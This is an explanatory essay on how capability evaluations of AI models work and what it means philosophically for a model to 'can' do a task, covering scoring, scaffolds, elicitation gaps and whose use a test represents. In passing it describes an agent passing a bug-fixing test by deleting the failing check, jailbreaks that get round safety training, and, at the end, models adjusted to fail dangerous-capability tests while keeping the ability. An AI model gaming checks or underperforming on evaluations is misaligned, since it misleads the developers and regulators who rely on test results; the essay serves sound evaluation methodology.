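# Testing Whether an AI Model Can Perform a Task: Normal Conditions and Legitimate Elicitation

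## What a capability test consists of

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a particular task, such as adding numbers or finding a fault in a computer program. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of text and that produce text in response to text. The public usually sees the result as a single number, such as 83 per cent on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). That number depends on the model and on many decisions by the tester, including how to word the question, which tools to supply, how long to let the model run, and what to count as success. Changing one of these decisions may change the number even though the model is the same.

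### From a question to a score

To test whether a language model can add two-digit numbers, a tester might pick 200 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99. Each pair, such as (47, 36), is a query. The model can't process a query directly, so the tester has to turn it into a prompt, such as "What is 47 + 36?" or "Add 47 and 36 and give only the total". One query can yield any number of prompts. A tokenizer program then cuts the prompt into tokens, the numbered chunks of text that the network takes as input. Depending on the tokenizer, "47" may be one token or two.

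What the network does with these tokens is narrower than one might expect. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token, and that is all. Other software has to turn the scores into text. Commonly it converts the scores z into probabilities by the rule

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j,

then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again, until a token comes up that marks the end. T is the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. So the same network with the same prompt may produce "83" on one run and "84" on the next. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests, as the International Network for Advanced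 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns. (The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union that works on testing methods.)

The success condition is the rule that determines whether an output counts as doing the task. If the output is "The total is 83.", it fails under a rule that accepts only the bare string "83" but passes under a rule that looks for the last number in the text. The tester records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, often runs several trials of each query because outputs are drawn at random, and averages the results. With 200 queries and 5 trials each, the score is the average of 1,000 results. A tester could instead count a query as solved if any of its five trials succeeds, which never gives a lower score but measures something different.

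In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) divide a test into much the same parts, and they warn against confusing the criterion with the metric in the last step. The criterion is the quality that makes an output good, which here is that the sum is correct. The metric is the function that turns judgements on that quality into a number. People who treat the two as the same thing can no longer ask whether the number suits the purpose.

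### When the model works as an agent

A bug-fixing test has the same parts, but a long loop replaces the single question and answer. Suppose a calendar program crashes every 29 February. The query is a user's report of the crash plus the program's code repository (its folder of files, with their history) from before anyone fixed the bug. A language model cannot open files by itself, so the tester adds a scaffold, software that calls the model repeatedly and passes it the results of its commands. The scaffold first sends the model the crash report and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command to list the files, and the scaffold runs it, adds the listing to the transcript, and calls the model again. This may go on for a hundred rounds, until the model outputs a command that means "finished" or the budget runs out. Because the model accepts only a limited length of input, the scaffold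 also needs a way to shorten the growing transcript. The test normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents mistaken commands from doing damage outside it.

At the end, the tester scores the changed repository, regardless of what the model wrote about its own success. Typically, automatic checks that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. A model could satisfy a careless version of this rule by deleting the failing check, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists among the loopholes testers should look for.

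An agent test can also go wrong in more ways that have nothing to do with the network. METR (2024), an organisation that tests whether AI models can act autonomously, gives the example of agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. In the calendar case, the model would never receive the crash report, and the score sheet would show a failure to fix bugs.

### The weights and what surrounds them

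A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. Together with the architecture, the plan of the computation, they determine the score each token gets, and they stay the same throughout an ordinary test. The rest of the test setup is the configuration. Carro and colleagues call it the "operational context" and explain it using the philosophers Harding and Sharadin's term "background conditions", which means the features of a test that are not part of the model and that a tester varies or holds fixed.

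| Part of the configuration | Adding two-digit numbers | Fixing the calendar bug |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Cuts "47" into one token or two | Cuts up code, including its indentation |
| Sampling settings | Temperature for a short answer | The same, but an unlucky draw can send a long run astray |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the request) | Often empty or a line about being helpful | Describes the tools and how to call them |
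| Prompt | The wording of the sum, perhaps after some solved examples | The crash report, perhaps with advice to run the checks before finishing |
| Reasoning mode (a setting for working through intermediate steps before answering) | Off: the total at once. On: units, carry, tens | On: plans and corrections between commands |
| Tools | None, or a calculator | Command line, file editor, perhaps a web browser |
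| Scaffold | Hardly any | The whole loop of calls, results and shortened transcripts |
| Inference budget (tokens, time or attempts per task) | A few tokens, more with reasoning on | Possibly millions of tokens or several hours |

Only some of these entries change what a test measures. A calculator does in the addition test, but a command line does not obviously do so in the bug test, since human programmers have one too.

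The hosting setup is another layer of the test, and it is easy to overlook because the tester may not control it or even know about it. Companies that host a model for others sometimes store its weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), or accept shorter inputs than the model could handle. The International Network's guide advises testers to record which provider they used, because the same model can have materially different capabilities with different hosts.

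### The terms of art

A *capability* is something a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. A model may be able to add two-digit numbers even if its standing instructions make it answer every sum with a joke.

A *propensity* is how often a model does something in a given setting, whether or not it can do otherwise. If a bug-fixing model deletes the failing check in 3 runs out of 100, its propensity to do so in that setting is 3%.

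*Elicitation* means using prompting, tools, computing budget or extra training to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes techniques ranging from prompts that encourage breaking a task into steps to setups where several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

An *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it would get with better elicitation. If a model repairs 30 of 100 bugs with a crude scaffold and would repair 50 with a good one, the gap is 20 percentage points. A tester who has only the crude scaffold cannot measure this gap directly.

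*Competence* is an underlying ability, and *performance* is the behaviour that shows it on one occasion. Someone who knows how to add but gets a sum wrong when half asleep has the competence but performs badly.

These definitions are workable but not settled. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, observe that the field has no agreed definition of a capability. The essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* likens capabilities to skills and contrasts them with propensities, but concedes that its author cannot say precisely how the two differ. A model that abandons the calendar bug after ten minutes, with most of its budget left, scores zero whether it lacks the skill or only has a habit of giving up early. METR treats giving up early as a fault that a little training or a better scaffold can usually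 remove, which suggests it is a habit. Still, we would hesitate to call a programmer skilled if they always gave up after ten minutes. What makes it true that a model "can" do something is a philosophical question, and it is disputed whether a stable competence underlies the model's varying performance.

### Where the model ends

To say what a model can do, we also need to say what counts as the model and what counts as its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the function from tokens to scores that the weights and architecture compute. They count even the tokenizer and the sampling procedure as background conditions. They regard this definition as largely a matter of convention, and defend it because it fits what researchers already do, which is to change prompts and sampling settings all the time and still speak of one model.

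The convention rests on a more general proposal that it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model to the extent that all evaluations of the model hold it fixed. If nobody ever ran a certain network without its usual tokenizer, it would make no difference whether "the model" included the tokenizer. Some researchers do change how text becomes tokens, which is a reason to leave the tokenizer out. The proposal also means that an agent can count as a new model, which Harding and Sharadin think appropriate when a scaffold chains model calls together in a sufficiently complex way.

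This seems sensible as far as it goes, and it shows why many disputes over the boundary are pointless, but it leaves open who must hold things fixed. A developer can remove the system prompt and the content filter, the software that blocks certain outputs, from its own model. An outside tester who reaches the model through the company's website cannot. Because these things are the same in all the outsider's tests, they look like part of the model, though the developer can plainly see that they are separate. If "all evaluations" includes the developer's private ones, the outsider may have no way to find out where the model ends. Habit causes a similar problem. If every tester happens to use the same clumsy prompt format, then under the rule the format may count as part of the model, and the failures it causes as the model's own inability, until somebody tries another format.

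Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, argue that even in the simplest use, a language model should be viewed as one part of a system, with the elicitation protocol (the prompt or extra training) as the other. This makes it hard to decide how much credit each part deserves for a result. For example, a prompt that explains and demonstrates the whole procedure for long multiplication can get a model to multiply when it could previously only add, and it is then unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or supplied one. When the system also includes tools and other software, they suggest that game theory might help, for example through the Shapley value, which credits each member of a team with the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the members could join.

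A tester could use the Shapley value to divide credit between a model and a scaffold for repairing the calendar program and 99 other bugs. The model alone repairs none because it cannot edit files, and the scaffold alone repairs none either. Together they repair 40, so the Shapley value credits each with 20. It would split the credit equally for any model and scaffold that repair nothing on their own, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to buy a better model or write a better scaffold. For that, the tester has to hold the scaffold fixed and swap the model, or hold the model fixed and swap the scaffold.

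It is least confusing to use "model" only for the weights and architecture, and to state the configuration with every result. "This model repaired 40 of 100 bugs in this scaffold with two million tokens per bug" leaves little room for dispute. The same difficulty arises in regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, applies to the most advanced general-purpose models and not to AI systems built from them. Yet its preamble says that risk assessment should consider the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as a company can reasonably foresee them.

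### Who relies on the answer

Developers use capability tests to decide whether a model is safe to release and whether a new training method improves on the old one. Researchers use the scores to compare methods, and regulators also rely on the tests. Under the European code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and match them to the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. The American standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of test reports.

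When a test wrongly concludes that a model can perform a task, it harms the people who act on the result. A firm that buys a bug-fixing agent because of an inflated score gets faulty repairs in its product and pays its own programmers to find them. A researcher may credit a training method with an improvement that came from the scaffold, and a regulator may hold back a harmless model.

Wrongly concluding that a model cannot perform a task can do harm later and to more people. The developer may release the model without safeguards it would otherwise have built, and someone may then bring out the ability with a better prompt or a little extra training. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on elicitation techniques, reports that people have found previously hidden capabilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot take them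 back. This is why METR wants a test to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, which thieves, users or the company's own staff might carry out.

The two mistakes call for opposite kinds of caution. The model in the earlier example repairs 30 bugs with a crude scaffold and would repair 50 with a good one. An office that worries about misuse should plan for 50, because attackers might use the good scaffold. A firm that owns only the crude scaffold should plan for 30.

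## What makes it true that a model can do a task

If a model repairs 30 bugs with one scaffold and the same model would repair 50 with another, saying that it "can" repair 50 is a claim about runs nobody has carried out, in conditions its owner may never create. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what makes such claims true of people, and Harding and Sharadin adapt those answers to machine learning in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* These claims concern what a model can do in general, not whether it will succeed on its next attempt, just as we say that someone can hit a home run without predicting that they will hit one on the next pitch.

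### One success

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If a tester hands him a forgery and he calls it a forgery, this shows very little, because a coin toss would give the right answer half the time.

Their counterpart for language models is an imaginary system, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in the vocabulary equally likely. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the chance that UNIFORM answers "What is 47 + 36?" with the single token "83" and then the end marker is 1 in 10 billion. UNIFORM also has a tiny but nonzero chance of repairing the calendar program flawlessly. If a model could do a task whenever success was possible, UNIFORM could do every task that can be done by producing text.

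The word "can" encourages this mistake. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, describe a small child, Susie, who hardly ever hits the dartboard but announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. It *can happen* that she hits it, but it is much less clear that she is *able* to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports a related distinction between simple and intentional abilities. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, but an intentional ability requires some control over the result.

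Being able to do a task therefore seems to require succeeding reliably over a range of queries. How reliable the model must be depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for a task like generating hate speech, a single success in any situation may be cause for concern.

### Reliable success under fixed conditions

A tester might fix one set of conditions, run many queries, and say that the model has the ability if it succeeds often enough. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability in roughly this way, as "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol". Many incompatible accounts of a system's inner workings fit the same outputs, so the paper cautiously limits its claims to what the protocol measured.

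Defining a capability by the test protocol is hard to fault as a way to report results, but it has odd consequences as an account of ability. Kevin will misjudge vases in a dim room, but nobody would say that he loses the ability when a light bulb fails and regains it when someone replaces the bulb. The lighting affects his performance, not his competence. Models are at least as sensitive to their surroundings. Solved examples in the prompt raise scores on many tasks, and Harding and Sharadin report that changing how the text was split into tokens also raised scores on one set of abstract reasoning puzzles. If the protocol defines the capability, each such change gives the model a new capability or takes one away. Worse, no test could *understate* what a model can do. The elicitation gap would be a difference between two capabilities, and there would be no hidden abilities for regulators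 to worry about.

### Reliable success under some conditions

The natural repair is to let the conditions vary. On what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, a model can do a task if and only if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. They suspect that most people in machine learning work with this idea, and it fits testers' practice of trying another prompt after a disappointing score.

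The name comes from Mandelkern and colleagues, who use it for a theory on which "Susie can hit the bullseye" means that her hitting it is compatible with certain facts about her and her circumstances. Susie's dart is a counterexample to that theory. They argue that considering only normal situations would not help, because Susie is able to utter "The world is everything that is the case", which would be as abnormal for a small child as hitting the bullseye. The machine-learning version avoids the problem because it requires reliability, and no choice of prompt makes UNIFORM reliable.

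This version fails because success can be a coincidence. Kevin may sort a whole collection correctly because he has seen these vases before and memorised their labels. Or he may be separating the battered vases from the well-kept ones, in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. (If his rule of thumb worked on every possible vase, Harding and Sharadin would grant that he has the ability, by way of the rule.) Their example for a language model is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model outputs the correct sum, 57, but this is no evidence that it can add. Neither is an output of 57 after an instruction to give a random number between 50 and 60.

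One right answer isn't reliable success, so these two prompts alone do not refute the orthodox analysis, but they can easily be turned into a strategy that does. In this framework, a prompting strategy can be any function from queries to inputs. One such strategy turns each pair (x, y) into "Whatever I ask, output T. What is x + y?", where the tester's software has already replaced T with the total. Any model that can copy a number then gets all 8,100 pairs right. It reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, so by the orthodox analysis it can add.

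Real tests have gone wrong in similar ways. BERT, an older language model, scored well on benchmarks that ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped when researchers built examples on which those rules gave wrong answers. GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning. Harding and Sharadin discuss both cases and conclude that an account of ability has to cover why a model succeeded as well as how often.

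### The conditional analysis

The classic way to do this for people is to add an "if". G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that a person can do something, in the sense that matters to free will, if and only if they would do it if they chose to (Kittle, 2023, *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*). Later philosophers mostly preferred "tried" to "chose", partly because people do many things without first choosing to. The analysis explains Susie rather well. It's unclear whether she would hit the bullseye if she tried, and equally unclear whether she is able to, but she would certainly produce the sentence about the world if she tried.

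Harding and Sharadin combine this "if" with the orthodox analysis. On their conditional analysis of model abilities, a model M is able to do a task if and only if:

A model can do a task when, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the model succeeds.

In this account, a model is "trying" when its output meets the condition after the "if", which doesn't require the model to have a will. Saying that an output is directed at adding is a way of explaining it, and the explanation is good to the extent that it predicts what the model would output if the input were different. In the copying case, "it is repeating the number in the instruction" predicts this better than "it is adding".

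The "if" in the definition is better read as requiring a high probability of success given an attempt, and enough attempts for that probability to be meaningful, than as the "if" of elementary logic. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a model whose outputs were never directed at adding would trivially satisfy the condition, and the copying prompt would prove that the model can add. This can't be the intended reading, since the test procedure in the same paper checks for reliable success *among attempts*. The paper gives no figure for how many attempts are enough.

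### Testing for an attempt

To apply the definition, a tester needs some way to tell whether an output is directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test with two conditions:

- The model produces a different output when the tester changes the input in a way that is relevant to the task.
- The model produces the same output when the tester changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to the task.

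A relevant change alters the query, while an irrelevant one alters only its presentation. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. The tester changes 23 to 24 and gets 58, then returns to the original numbers, asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", and gets 57 again, so the output passes both conditions. If the tester instead tells the model to output 57, it still gives 57 when 23 changes to 24, so the output fails the first condition. If the tester tells it to give a random number between 50 and 60, the output will probably change when the tester writes "plus" for "+", so it fails the second.

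The tester can use the same method to check the rival explanation, that the model is repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, changing that number from 57 to 61 should change the model's output, while replacing the word "output" in the instruction with "say" should leave it unchanged.

Both conditions need to be more precise in practice. The changes to the query have to alter the correct answer, since a perfect adder outputs 57 for both 23 + 34 and 24 + 33. Because sampling is random, the tester also has to compare rates over several runs rather than single outputs.

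The test deliberately lets some wrong outputs pass, because an account that allowed only successful attempts would make every model infallible. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input is a relevant change. It is often unclear how much a question must be reworded to differ enough from a version the model may have memorised. And no behavioural test can separate two abilities that would produce exactly the same behaviour under all conditions, as genuine understanding of language and mere sensitivity to word statistics might. For such cases, they suggest looking inside the network and intervening on its internal representations.

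### The five-step protocol

The definition and the test together give a procedure:

1. Fix what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and go through steps 3 and 4 for each set.
3. Turn each query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Apply a test for attempts, registered in advance, to each output, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
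5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, conclude that it can do the task. If there is none, conclude that it cannot.

Suppose a tester runs 200 sums under three sets of conditions, with these results:

| Conditions | Correct outputs, of 200 | Attempts | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt that asks for a joke in reply to every sum | 6 | 6 | 6 (100%) |
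| Plain question | 171 | 190 | 171 (90%) |
| Prompt that already contains the total | 200 | 0 | None |

The orthodox analysis would judge the model by the bottom row, which proves only that the model can copy. The conditional analysis ignores that row because it contains no attempts. The top row has the highest success rate among attempts, but six sums are weak evidence. A model that got only 60 per cent of its attempts right would still get six out of six about one time in 21. The six sums may also have been unusually easy, and Harding and Sharadin warn against making claims about an ability when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries. The verdict should therefore rest on the middle row, which shows that the model can add two-digit numbers if 90 per cent is reliable enough for the purpose.

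The negative half of step 5 is less secure. The definition speaks of *any* set of background conditions, and the tester has tried three.

### Explaining failures away

It is dangerous to let testers throw outputs away when they want a particular result. Suppose a model adds each column of digits correctly but never carries, so it answers 47 + 36 with 73. It gets the total right whenever the units add up to less than ten, which happens for 55 per cent of the pairs. Its wrong totals pass the behavioural test because they change when the numbers change and stay the same when the question is reworded. They therefore count as failed attempts, and the model scores 55 per cent. It seems correct to conclude that the model can't reliably add.

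But a developer who wanted a better score could say that 73 is a successful attempt at adding without carrying, rather than a failed attempt at adding. This explanation predicts the output exactly, whereas "it is adding" predicts 83. The developer could then throw out every pair that needs a carry and report 100 per cent on the rest. The same trick works for any systematic error, because there is always some other task for which the erroneous outputs are correct.

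Harding and Sharadin reply that the tester must register the test for what counts as an attempt in advance, and so can't invent an excuse after seeing the wrong answers. Every discarded output also weakens the evidence for the final verdict. When too few attempts remain, they recommend success conditions based on the model's internal states. One can also require the tester to apply any explanation for discarding outputs consistently. "It adds without carrying" predicts the model's right totals as well as its wrong ones, so a developer who adopts that explanation has to discard them all, which leaves no attempts to support a claim of ability.

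This stops the crude version of the trick, but harder cases remain, such as a model whose every total is exactly one too low. Its outputs pass the behavioural test, as the carry-less model's do, yet it is hard to see how it could produce them without computing the true total or something equivalent. The tester could count the outputs as failed attempts and conclude that the model cannot add, or discard them and have no evidence either way. Neither result seems right, and more testing under the same conditions won't give a better one. The tester would have to find a prompt that removes the error or examine the model's internals.

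Agents raise further problems. If a tester rewords the report of the calendar crash, a competent agent may well write a different repair that works equally well, so "the same output" has to mean the same effect, not the same text. It is also unclear whether the agent that gives up after ten minutes has attempted the repair and failed, or stopped attempting it. Harding and Sharadin leave open how best to test for attempts in systems built from language models, but they are right that testers need a way to do it. A well-known study of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, counted a test as successful whenever the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the harmful request, and relied on human judgement to decide what qualified.

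### Models that cannot try

The conditional analysis of human ability fell out of favour around 1970, largely because of an objection by Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer. In Lehrer's example, someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy. Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy and cannot bring himself even to try to take a piece. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so he would have succeeded if he had tried. The analysis therefore wrongly implies that he is able to take a piece.

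The corresponding case for a model is perfect safety training. Harding and Sharadin think present safety training mostly makes models less likely to attempt harmful tasks and has little effect on their success when they do attempt them. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could ever produce an attempt at hate speech. We would want to say that the training had removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin grant that this is a problem, but they doubt that "it would succeed if it tried" has a definite truth value when "trying" means as little as it does in their account.

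They point to an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues, on which a person can do something if and only if there is some *practically available* action such that they would do the thing if they tried to do that action. The action they try may differ from the thing they end up doing. For example, a healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and spoil it. If he tried to work on a paper instead, he would breathe normally. An action is typically practically available to someone who could reasonably decide in favour of it as a way of reaching the goal, and taking the candy is not available to Larry in this sense.

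On Mandelkern and colleagues' account, whether an action is available depends partly on what the agent knows. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she doesn't know which. She can press any of them, but there is a clear sense in which she can't win the prize. A model that can output each of a hundred passwords is in the same position if it has no information about which one opens the account. Mandelkern and colleagues allow that there is also an objective sense in which Lizzie can win ("she just has to push the seventh button"). Schwarz, another philosopher, thinks conditional analyses track neither sense. Two people may each be able to do something that amounts to a certain result, though neither has that result as an option. A conditional analysis can count one of them as able to bring it about and the other as unable, and Schwarz sees no useful sense of "can" that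 would separate them.

The amendment itself faces objections. Kittle imagines that Larry doesn't know about his phobia. Larry could then reasonably decide to take a candy, so the action is practically available to him, and the amended analysis wrongly implies that he can take one. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, give a version in which a well-meaning therapist has misled the patient about her condition. Kittle also argues that the whole approach is circular. On this argument, trying to take a candy is simply acting, under a description that leaves open whether the action succeeds, and not a separate event that comes before taking it. Asking whether Larry can try therefore repeats the original question, and whatever condition answers it makes the "if" clause redundant.

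The circularity objection is much weaker for models, because a pattern in how outputs vary with inputs takes the place of trying, and a tester can look for that pattern without first knowing what the model can do. The problem of being misled about one's phobias doesn't arise for text-only models, because Harding and Sharadin drop the reasonable decision in their case. They suggest that an action is practically available to such a model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

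This suggestion creates a new problem because it makes a model's capabilities depend on its propensities. If a model almost never attempts a task, the amended account may imply that it can barely do the task, however well its rare attempts turn out. The analysis avoids this problem because it only has to hold under *some* background conditions. A model that refuses a request a million times under ordinary prompts still has the ability as long as one prompt makes an attempt likely. It lacks the ability only if no prompt does, and a tester cannot establish that by trying prompts one at a time.

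Kearl and Wallace object more generally that conditional analyses take for granted an agent's ability to perform basic actions, such as raising an arm, and so can't explain what ability ultimately is. This objection matters a good deal to the philosophy of free will but less here, because the closest thing a language model has to a basic action is outputting a token, and the network's arithmetic and the sampling rule explain how that happens.

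### Masked abilities and particular deployments

Suppose a vase is wrapped in thick bubble wrap that you can't remove at the moment, so you can't break it by dropping it. Mandelkern and colleagues say that you still have the general ability to break it but lack the specific one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction with a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, but serving isn't an option for her.

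Harding and Sharadin say that the bubble wrap *masks* the ability. They take the term from the "new dispositionalists", philosophers who hold that an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries. (Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this theory shares some of the conditional analysis's problems.) A model behind a perfect output filter is like the wrapped vase. The filter blocks any hate speech the model produces, so users never see it. The system of model and filter cannot produce hate speech, but the model still can, because the filter is a background condition and there are other conditions without it. The model has the general ability but lacks the *deployment-specific* one.

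To a user, a model with a perfect hate speech filter looks the same as one perfectly trained not to produce hate speech. But if someone steals the weights without the filter, the filtered model will produce hate speech on request. The trained model won't, at least until the thief trains it further, which on Harding and Sharadin's view would make it a different model.

A model can also have a deployment-specific ability without the general one. Kevin, who has memorised his vases, could do the job for an auctioneer who sells only those vases. Similarly, a model that repeats memorised answers will work well in a deployment where no new questions come up. To evaluate such an ability, a tester has to choose queries like those the model will receive, decide which background conditions users can change and which the developer fixes, and, when testing whether the model is attempting the task, change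 the input only in ways that could occur in that deployment.

On this account, success under some conditions, normal or not, is enough for a general ability. Mandelkern and colleagues instead tie general abilities to success in enough normal situations, but Kittle gives a good counterexample. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both can memorise a pack of cards, but there are no normal conditions for doing so. Requiring only "some conditions" avoids this problem and the need to pretend that one prompt format is normal for every model. However, it also means that a model can do a task even if it succeeds only after a string of characters that no user would ever type. This standard therefore suits an office that worries about misuse better than a firm choosing a bookkeeping assistant.

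### Accounts without the "if"

Carro and colleagues adopt the conditional analysis in their framework for evaluations, but others do not. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) rejects the requirement that a capability be a real thing inside the model that causes its scores. On this view, talking about capabilities is justified because it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. This modest position still faces the problem of coincidence. Saying that the model with the copying prompt "can add" would not help predict what happens when the prompt no longer contains the total, so anyone who cares about prediction will still need something like the test for attempts.

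*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) proposes that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations. This makes it easy to say that one agent is more able than another. Schwarz directs his objection at this view too.

The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* also spreads success over many situations, by averaging. *Position* (2025) starts from classical test theory, the standard model behind many school examinations, in which a score is a true ability plus random error, and adds a term for the wording of the question:

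score = θ + s(x) + ε

Here θ is the model's ability, s(x) is how much the wording x raises or lowers the score, and ε is random error. Repeated tests with a single wording cannot separate θ from s(x), because a model with an ability of 70 and a wording that adds 10 points produces the same scores as a model with an ability of 80 and a wording that adds nothing. The paper gets around this by assuming that the effects of wording cancel out over the "natural" variations, so the average score over those variations gives the model's ability.

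The paper argues that different theories of capability yield results that cannot be compared, without saying that this theory is the correct one. The contrast with the conditional analysis shows the problem. Suppose a model attempts every sum, gets 90 per cent right with one wording, and gets 50 per cent right with each of nine others. The conditional analysis uses the result under the best conditions, which is 90 per cent, whereas the average across all ten wordings is 54 per cent.

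## Choosing the conditions of use the test stands for

Whether to report 90 per cent or 54 depends on who will use the model. Someone who always uses the one good wording will see 90, while people who each pick one of the ten wordings at random will average 54. A tester therefore has to decide whose use the test stands for before choosing prompts, tools or budgets.

A fair test needs a more specific standard than "normal conditions", because "normal" may refer to the product as an ordinary user finds it, the way a skilled user works with it, what a criminal with a certain amount of skill and money would do, or the best result anyone could plausibly reach. A model can pass under one of these standards and fail under another without contradiction. Under the definition used by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, elicitation only needs to aim for the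 level of ability that matters to the question, which may be below the model's upper limit.

### The product as shipped

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about mortgages. The customers will type short, vague questions with spelling mistakes. They won't choose the system prompt or the reasoning mode, and many of them won't try again after a bad answer. If a safety filter makes the chatbot refuse a harmless question, it doesn't help the bank that the weights could have produced a good answer.

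The reason to test the product as shipped is that customers will use it under those conditions. For a customer-facing application, the International Network advises testers to approximate real use in prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. The results are useful for decisions about the product itself, such as whether to buy it, release it or promise customers that it works.

Results from testing a deployed product are a poor basis for claims about the underlying model. The developer can change the system prompt at any time, and a low score may be due to a filter that another product built on the same weights lacks. The results also give little reassurance about misuse, because people who want to do harm will try again after a refusal.

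### A skilled user

People get better at using a tool with practice. A firm whose programmers will use a bug-fixing agent every day should care more about the results they get after a month of practice than the results they get on the first morning, so it makes sense to test the agent with good instructions and the tools the programmers normally use.

If every model gets the same prompt, the comparison may favour whichever model the prompt suits. The International Network recommends scoring all outputs in the same way, but lets testers vary the prompts and settings between models when they want to know what each model can do.

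The term "skilled user" is vague enough to fit any result. A developer may spend three weeks perfecting a prompt and then report the score as what a skilled user would get, although hardly any user would put in that much work. A developer who makes such a claim needs to state how long the user practised, on what sort of task, and with what documentation.

### A malicious actor with stated skill and money

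A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know who could use the model to do harm they couldn't do without it. A test of the product as shipped tends to understate this added risk. A test for the best achievable result can overstate it, because a team skilled enough to reach that result may be able to do the harm unaided. The alternative is to describe the attacker first, then give the model the help such an attacker could give it.

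The AI Security Institute distinguishes attackers by their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in the subject (which helps them write prompts and judge the outputs), and their access to the computing power that more demanding methods need. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests taking an inexperienced attacker's prompts directly from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. A tester who improved those prompts would no longer be testing what an inexperienced attacker could do.

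The institute's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist with three aims:

- **Scientific rigour.** Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent test data from leaking into the tuning.
- **Shared knowledge.** They record the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the effort.
- **Craft.** They repair egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help.

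Trying every elicitation technique is appropriate when the test represents a capable attacker, but not when it represents a novice, so the tester has to decide which attacker to represent before applying the checklist. This choice can greatly affect the measured performance. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

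A description of an attacker can be specific. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one kind of threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. That definition concerns the theft of model weights and other attacks on the model's developer, but a tester could write a similar one, converting the people, months and money into hours of prompt-writing and a computing budget.

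However, a claim about what a novice can do with a model should include a date, because a novice can download a jailbreak or a good scaffold once an expert publishes it. The AI Security Institute lists new agent frameworks and new ways around safeguards among the developments that could justify testing a model again after its release.

### The best result anyone could plausibly reach

METR aims higher in its guidelines of March 2024. It wants the final score to represent the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", and gives three reasons for not simply testing the model as it is:

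- Someone with access to the weights may modify the model.
- Even if the weights are safe, it is hard to put a limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve, and a widely used model will have many users trying many approaches.
- The developer may have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the relevant ability. Active efforts to improve the model's results make this kind of cheating harder.

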